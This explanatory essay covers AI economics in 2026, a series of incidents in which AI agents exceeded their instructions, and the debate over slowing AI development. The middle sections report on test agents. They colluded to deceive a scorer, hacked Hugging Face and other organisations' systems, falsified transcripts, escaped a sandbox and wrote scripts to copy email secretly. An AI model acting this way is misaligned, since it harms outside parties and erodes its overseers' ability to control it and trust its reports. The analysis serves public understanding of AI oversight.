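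Financing this is getting harder because investors have become choosier, though they are still willing to pay for AI. Khaleej Times reports that borrowing costs have risen and that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* reports that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 25.5% of its market value in November, and that the Nasdaq index had its worst November since 2008. OpenAI cut its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion. Yet during the slump Anthropic sold shares in the largest stock-market listing in history. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the amount at $81.3 billion, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts it at more than $107 billion including private sales.

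Chips are scarce as well as expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs it much more than capacity under long contracts. Todd notes that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years in which computation got about 30% cheaper annually. AI processors also need fast memory to supply them with data, and only a few companies make it, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. New memory plants take years to build, so extra money cannot quickly increase the supply.

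The electricity available to a data center depends on its location. The largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Running at full power all year, it would use as much electricity as nearly 800,000 American homes. A site of that size needs power plants, grid connections and permits, and its neighbors may object. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that many American politicians now want to pause approvals for new data centers. A pause would leave existing centers running, so most of its effect on AI would be delayed.

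### If spending stopped growing

Computing power would keep growing even if investment stayed at the 2026 level. If computation again became 30% cheaper each year, the same budget would buy 1.43 times as much every year. If the budget also grew by 77% a year, it would buy 2.5 times as much. If better algorithms also tripled efficiency each year, roughly as they have in the past, effective compute would grow 4.3-fold a year with flat spending and 7.6-fold with rising spending. Capability scores have tended to rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, so they would rise a little over a quarter more slowly with flat spending. The slowdown would be larger if algorithms also improved more slowly for lack of chips to test them on.

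Companies would also have to decide how to use their chips. Rajan in Mint expects investors to make them spend less on developing models and more on serving customers. A laboratory convinced that it was close to automating its research might do the opposite, especially if it had enough cash. At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses without any revenue. Its stock-market listing and private share sales have since raised roughly $100 billion more.

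A fall in investment would therefore affect forecasts for the 2030s much more than forecasts for 2027. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* describes how the fall could spread. If OpenAI struggles to earn money from its models, investors may doubt its future need for infrastructure and, in turn, the spending planned across the industry. Someone who expects superintelligence only after another decade of rapidly growing investment has to assume that customers will eventually pay for that investment.

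### What slow effects imply about superintelligence

The modest economic effects so far are fairly good evidence that AI is not yet AGI. If a system matched skilled people at most intellectual work, a company could use it much as it uses a contractor, without first redesigning its business. If such a system were already cheap and widely available, more companies should have noticed some effect on profits than the 37% that did in McKinsey's survey.

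The same figures are weak evidence of how soon superintelligence could arrive. We would expect the Census Bureau to find slow growth in 2026 whether self-improvement takes off in 2027 or fails for decades, because firms can adopt only released models and need time to do so.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the world would not change overnight if a company built superintelligence. A superhuman medical researcher would still need patients for its trials, and a hospital would still want to know who was liable for its mistakes. But these limits work because people decide whether to adopt a system and what to let it do. They offer much less protection against an agent that gains access to other people's computers without permission.

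## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. This is the best documented of a series of similar cases from 2026. Reports on such cases can show which safeguards failed, but not how often agents behave this way unless they include a count of runs without such incidents. They also cannot show how much damage a stronger model would do, because that depends on how abilities and behavior change from one model to the next.

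### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

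*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events for METR and Redwood Research from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given these programs began looking for ways to cheat.

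On 8 July one agent left a request for help in a store of software packages that all the agents could reach. Others replied, and the store became a message board for about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. So they started several joint projects to deceive the scorer, and some looked for clues about it at Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used flaws in the company's software to gain control of some of its servers. About 700 agents took part.

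The whole attack was an attempt to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

### Motive and harm

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents wanted reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's account is better founded, because Hugging Face had to infer the motive from about 17,600 recorded actions, while METR could also read the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. In these notes, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help everyone on the board and were generally inclined to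 help their "peers".

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. This is one of the few available rates for such behavior, but it covers only agents that had already found the board and mostly had impossible tasks. If the "tens of thousands" of agents launched means at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them.

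At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified some entries. As far as METR could tell, they did so only in small trials. When agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer, but the false entries could also have misled a human supervisor who relied on them.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be related to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also misused an account and an application belonging to customers of two other companies. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Stuart Russell, a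 computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI" (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). His description goes further than OpenAI's report, which describes a compromise of research systems with no effect on its products or its customers' data.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents in the attack, including all the main coordinators, shut down at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not stop the attack, and connected it with its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

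There had been warnings since May, when agents began leaving each other messages. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator rights over the package store. They fixed the flaw responsible and resumed cyber testing two days later.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, agreed on the questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and warn that it may have described the agents too charitably or exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also did not examine how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something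 worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier listed both among the questions an investigation should cover. The answers to these questions would be the most informative about future models.

### Other cases

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What the agents did | Source of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | Broke into three companies' systems during tests | Anthropic |
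| September | OpenAI | Accessed four Australian government websites, including a Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI | Left a training sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI |
| 15 October | Several companies | Read personal data and business records at Indian organizations | The developers, through India's cybersecurity agency |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but did not run them | OpenAI |

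*India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that Anthropic's agents used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and that the three companies had not noticed. In the Australian case, which California's lawyers date to June, an agent got past the Medicare portal's controls and reached non-public files. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among them. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and they cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behavior during cyber testing.

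The event of 20 September did little harm, but the security upgrades that OpenAI had made after July proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI noticed the agent within minutes, compared with more than a week in July. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for about two more hours until people intervened. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

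In India, none of the affected organizations had detected the agents. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the weaknesses were conventional ones, such as passwords and keys left in public code. A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited.

In the November email case, OpenAI suspects that safety training caused a new kind of misbehavior, but it isn't sure. The training was meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

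The public cases are only part of the total. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The number can't be turned into a rate, partly because the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident even though it involved 700 agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

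### Amodei's inference

In September 2026, Amodei named the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. He accepts that it hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument depends on several premises, some of them unstated.

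| Premise | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents worked together to attack a company that was not part of their task | Observed | Transcripts and server records from July |
| Agents from other developers also exceed their limits | Observed, in milder forms | Anthropic's test breaches and the Indian cases |
| A swarm will be able to seize the internet and keep it within 6–12 months | Assumed | The recent pace of progress |
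| Its misalignment will be about as bad as in July | Assumed | Further incidents since July |
| It will escape, and nobody will contain it in time | Assumed | Slow responses in July and September |
| It will have a reason to seize computers on that scale | Assumed | Agents in July took over outside systems to reach their target |

The boldest premise is the one about ability. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents will handle tasks about 3 times as long in 6 months and 10 times as long in 12. That would be a large gain, but time horizons do not measure whether an attacker can keep control of millions of computers while their owners try to remove it. Defenders will also have better AI.

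Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes an AI-run campaign, directed by criminals and reported in September, that compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries through flaws in print-management software. In most of these organizations, the attackers did not gain full administrator control. AI can already spread an attack widely, but taking over the internet would be much harder.

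It is harder to judge whether misalignment will stay at the July level, because METR did not investigate its causes. OpenAI says it is changing how it trains and monitors its models, which could make later ones safer. But its technical report also says that persistence is valuable and can amplify misalignment, so companies have a commercial reason to keep training for a trait that contributed to the attack.

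Amodei's description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" makes it sound more unified than it was. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, but METR also found that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

A swarm could do great damage without seeking power. The agents in July were only trying to pass a test, and they still took over other people's systems to do so. However, they did this to reach one company, and it is unclear why a similar goal would require taking over the whole internet. Together, the observed premises make a more damaging incident plausible, but they do not support a date for a catastrophe.

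### The ordinary-failure reading

The opposing view is that people made avoidable mistakes with powerful software. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses missed warnings and gaps in monitoring. The test was also unusually likely to provoke cheating because it gave agents impossible tasks and generous budgets. METR thinks OpenAI's usual cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

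Much of this is right, and OpenAI's account supports it. But companies have to run some tests without filters to find out what a model can do, so the same conditions will recur with stronger models. A weak sandbox also does not explain why agents continued the attack after recognizing that it was out of bounds. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

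Ordinary security practice would have prevented many of the other cases. The Indian organizations, for example, could have removed their exposed passwords. But India's cybersecurity agency found that AI exploited such weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers, which leaves defenders less time to correct mistakes. In July the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which no customer could have fixed in advance.

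The small amount of damage is encouraging only if a repeat would also do little damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", so the agents' limited aims probably reduced the harm. The unexplained shutdown on 12 July may also have helped, but a company cannot count on either next time.

Skeptics also suspect that AI companies tell alarming stories to make their products seem powerful. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) answers that the danger may be real even if the companies are trying to fool the public. Self-interest is a good reason to discount Amodei's prediction, which nobody can check yet, but not to doubt the July attack, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI did and METR read the transcripts. OpenAI's late disclosures also look more like fear of bad publicity than marketing,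 and the incidents have since led to a lawsuit against the company.

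## The case for slowing down

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and the company was able to lock them out. The main argument for slowing AI down concerns failures that nobody could reverse. It runs as follows:

1. The capabilities of AI may outgrow people's means of checking and directing it.
2. Some of the resulting failures would be irreversible.
3. The work of preventing them takes calendar time, which extra money and chips cannot fully replace.
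4. Slower progress therefore lowers the risk.

### Whether the premises hold

Some of the best evidence that capabilities may outgrow oversight comes from the AI companies. Developers check a model by testing how it behaves and by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes while it reasons. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the next models to be harder to audit with today's main methods and better at noticing when they are being tested. He thinks AI will also speed up safety research, but not enough to keep up with the improvements it could bring to pretraining.

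The experiments by Chen and colleagues are some evidence that oversight can keep up, since agents corrected ten kinds of bad behavior in small models within days. But those agents had a score to raise, and the hard part of checking a stronger model is knowing what to score. So oversight may still fall behind, but this isn't certain. The danger would be greatest while progress was fastest. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who says the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously".

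Some irreversible failures are easy to imagine. A company cannot recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, and nobody can recall an engineered virus. Losing control to a superintelligence would be irreversible almost by definition, because a system far more capable than people could prevent them from correcting it. But this doesn't show how likely anyone is to build a system that resists correction.

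Much safety work takes calendar time. Evaluators need weeks to see how a model behaves on long tasks, and legislators need months to write a law. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues after it postponed its next pretraining run, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were or whether staff could have fixed them without the delay. Other safety work depends more on having good models. If AI comes to do most of the research on alignment, slowing AI will slow that research too, and each month of delay will achieve less.

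Even if all three premises are true, slower progress lowers the risk only if people use the time well, less careful developers don't take the lead, and progress doesn't catch up in a single jump afterwards. On the second condition, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think.

### Two kinds of precaution

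A strong precautionary principle forbids an activity until its promoters have proved it safe, so nobody could build superintelligence while any chance of catastrophe remained. But delay can also cause irreversible losses. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI can find cures, some people will die because a slowdown delayed those cures. A principle that forbids every irreversible loss would rule out both building superintelligence and waiting.

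A weaker claim avoids this problem. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, for the development of wild land, that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and more information is on the way. Suppose that a new kind of AI has a chance p of causing an irreversible loss L. A delay costs C, mainly in benefits that arrive later. If the danger is real, the delay has a chance q of revealing or removing it in time. Waiting is then worthwhile when

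p · q · L > C

If p is 10% and q is 20%, a delay is worthwhile as long as its drawbacks amount to less than 2% of L. If nobody learns or fixes anything during the delay, q is zero and the delay has only drawbacks. If people could reverse the damage, L would be much smaller, and it might be better to start at once and correct mistakes later.

The weaker claim supports a delay of some length, but not necessarily an endless one. The first year of waiting will probably teach researchers more than the fifth, so q falls while the losses from waiting continue. Treating human extinction as an infinite loss avoids this conclusion, but then even a tiny chance of preventing it justifies any delay, which is the strong principle again. Delay can also add to the danger, for example by letting a less careful developer get ahead, and C must include this added danger.

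### Calls for a pause or a ban

In March 2023, a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading companies stopped training such systems.

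Later demands went further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a worldwide halt and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The narrower *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A signatory could therefore still welcome better chatbots, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop progress long before superintelligence.

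"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies, followed in July 2026. It asks for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter calls for the ability to slow down, so people can sign it without wanting to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who signed it, says that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

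The same month, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", which centers on a system of AI regulation run jointly with China (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The plan would pause frontier research for a couple of years. Kokotajlo says the aim is to avoid the risks so that people can enjoy the growth.

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in Congress in September. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona also demanded a pause and a ban, and said that action "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams. Paul Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better, thezvi reports. Some campaigners don't want to wait for a law or a treaty. They advocate "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), under which OpenAI or Anthropic would stop on its own.

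### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In June 2026, he wrote that measures that mainly keep options open, such as transparency laws and export controls, were not enough. By September, faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him to call for a slowdown.

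He now considers the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how alignment succeeds and fails. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for better day-to-day operations, alignment, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

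His bacteria comparison is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out other uses of time. The 2023 letter also called for shared safety protocols and new regulators, neither of which required better models. Amodei is now asking Congress for rules that it could have started writing then. His reasoning also implies that a slowdown is most valuable shortly before models become dangerous, so somebody has to recognize when that point is near. Anthropic's public August report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated, so there is reason to worry that companies will recognize the danger approaching too late.

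### Five principles for a law

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a US law with five elements. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before every frontier training run. The government or licensed testers would examine new models and could block their release. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. A speed limit would restrict the use of new models in AI research. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes the last element, pacing the frontier, as stopping development when it passes certain thresholds. On that description, Amodei would accept a conditional stop, though he rejects a general pause.

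Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that the assessments and tests would have any force. A company could write a report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and thezvi points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it.

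### Fourteen days or ninety

The speed limit is the most original part of the plan. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next.

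The effect depends on how often new models appear. Judging by the finishing dates of the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR listed, Anthropic finished a new one roughly every five or six weeks, though the average gap could have been anywhere from about two weeks to two months. Its public releases of Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November were a similar 48 days apart. At this pace, if each model were held back for 14 days, Anthropic's researchers would usually start using it before its successor existed. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, one or two successors would probably have finished training by then, so the researchers would always work with a model one or two generations behind the best.

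We can roughly calculate how much that would slow them down. Suppose Anthropic's models gain 30 points a year on the Epoch index, twice the general trend. A 60-day wait would then set researchers back about 5 points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point adds 9% to research effort, so effort would fall by about a third. If labor and computation matter equally, algorithms would improve about a fifth more slowly. With a 14-day wait, they would improve about 5% more slowly.

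In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a full model from the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Extending their two results linearly gives a delay of about half a year for a 90-day wait, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. These figures depend on a model whose users disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive, but the explanation for the short delay is convincing without the model.

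Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to the point of no return, six 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days. This calculation favors Anthropic because it treats each wait as a complete stop.

The wait would be more useful as a quarantine. A misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its flaws, perhaps deliberately, and 60 days would give evaluators time to look for them first. This benefit does not depend on how long the wait delays superintelligence, but two months may not be enough to find the flaws, especially if audits become less reliable, as Pachocki expects.

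The rule would also be hard to define. Work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable, so a company could label much of its capability research as safety research. It could also improve its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "significantly greater". A strict rule might prohibit too much. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who works at OpenAI, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but warns against treating every use of AI in AI research as dangerous. A rule that banned even routine uses, such as filtering data, would be a heavy burden and add little safety.

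Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* is less strict, proposing that a laboratory commit to a safe speed unless that would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is sensible for one company, but if every company considers its rivals less cautious, none slows down. This is the best argument for putting the limit in law.

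### Limits relative to people

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

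This reason for restraint is stronger than Amodei's because solving alignment would not remove it. It is also vaguer. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Pachocki supplied some of the details eight days earlier. He proposed a common limit that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor chains of thought. The limit would use log-perplexity (the logarithm of the perplexity score described earlier, where lower is better) and other measurements.

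| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Model used on open mathematics problems in 2026 | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking proofs |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown new capabilities |

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computation because it also accounts for better algorithms, but perplexity mainly measures pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, reasoning models arrived and METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models grew about 60-fold. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this progress.

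Pachocki acknowledges that gap and several others. Laboratories train on different data and test on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which no other company can use as a test. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement could bring a large gain in ability, so equal improvements in score would not be equally safe. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

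The score also has no human reference point. It can rank two models from the same laboratory, but it does not measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date. For now, the proposal is a reason to collect comparable data, and any actual limit would have to rely mostly on other tests.

### Verification and secret work

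Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on very large training runs more easily than with a waiting period, because data centers that draw as much power as a city are hard to hide. A waiting period restricts what engineers do with an existing model, in data centers that would be running at full power anyway, so only someone with access to a company's internal records could tell whether its engineers had broken the rule.

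Amodei says embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. But thezvi reports that the laboratories have not granted everything "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Governments that distrust each other are even less likely to let inspectors read their laboratories' records. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other, and the employees' letter makes a similar request. Both requests suggest that the technology is not ready. Plan A depends on it, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls the plan's measures against cheating "pretty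 far-out".

Secret work also gets easier over time. If the efficiency of algorithms triples each year, a training run that needs a 946-megawatt site like Colossus 2 today would need about 35 megawatts in three years. A long ban would therefore need ever stricter limits on chips, or control over research, which Yudkowsky and Soares also want. A pause of a year or two would be much easier to verify, because it could rely on watching the largest sites.

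### The jump after a pause

Opponents of a pause also fear a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose companies stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If their computing power grows 2.5-fold each year and their algorithmic efficiency triples each year, their effective compute will be 56 times as large by the end of the pause. At 6.5 points on Epoch's index for each e-fold increase in effective compute, the next model could score 26 points higher than the last, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

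The companies might have reached that level in two years without a pause, so the stockpile does not make them more advanced than they would have been. But they would have skipped the intermediate models, whose failures could have served as warnings. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the jump would shrink to about 12 points. A law could reduce it further by letting companies increase the size of training runs only in steps. An advantage of pacing over a pause is that developers continue to train and study each model in turn.

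### Using the time

A delay helps only if something improves in the meantime. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. If pacing becomes necessary, they want incentives for companies that cross a danger threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. That would make better use of a delay than leaving researchers free to prepare the next major advance.

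The condition for resuming matters as much as the length of the delay. A 60-day delay ends whether or not anyone has found out what the new model might do wrong. A milestone such as the one Pachocki suggests, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, makes resuming depend on a result, though companies could lobby for an easy test, and an impossible one would turn a pause into a ban. Anthropic has set a date for its own delay and promised to extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

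## The case for keeping the pace

Any delay to a new model also delays whatever good the model would have done. Some opponents of a slowdown accept that AI is dangerous but think the benefits lost to waiting matter more. Others see hardly any danger. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax", the columnist Aditya Sinha writes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

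### Lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, now offers the most detailed argument against a long wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse aging.

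A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a share f of those deaths. A year's delay postpones that benefit by a year and costs 60f million lives. If the delay also lowers the chance of human extinction by d, it saves 8 billion × d lives on average. The two are equal when

d = (60 million × f) / 8 billion = 0.0075f

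or 0.75f percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (f) | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.04 points |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.38 points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and f at 50% should accept a year's delay if it removes more than about 4% of the danger. At a 0.1% chance of extinction, they should reject it, because even removing all of the danger would save too few lives to justify the delay.

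Counting years of life instead of lives favors waiting if AI only cures diseases. Most people who die are old, and a cure might give them ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, so the break-even point falls to about 0.19f points. If AI stopped aging, each person it saved would gain centuries, but extinction would take just as many years from everyone else, so the break-even point would return to about 0.75f points.

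Counting future generations changes the result most. People born centuries from now lose almost nothing if AI arrives a year later, but extinction would prevent them from existing. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before AI can help prevent it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is the greater danger, and to increase it if the other dangers are greater. If those dangers add up to 0.1% a year, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Taking some risk can be rational even on this view. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking for humanity.

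Nobody has a good estimate of f. It could approach 100% if Bostrom is right about aging, but it should include only deaths that present models could not help prevent. If those models could eventually prevent 10% of deaths and superintelligence 50%, f would be 40%. If present models already generate more candidate drugs than hospitals can test, a year without a better model may delay cures by much less than a year.

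Going slower could even bring the benefits sooner, as Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. For example, it might prevent a serious accident that could provoke a ban far longer than any pause now under discussion.

### Growth against extinction

Faster economic growth is the other large benefit, and Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much danger it could justify. In his example, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of extinction. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. For them, a 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the loss would be 12%, and they should stop immediately.

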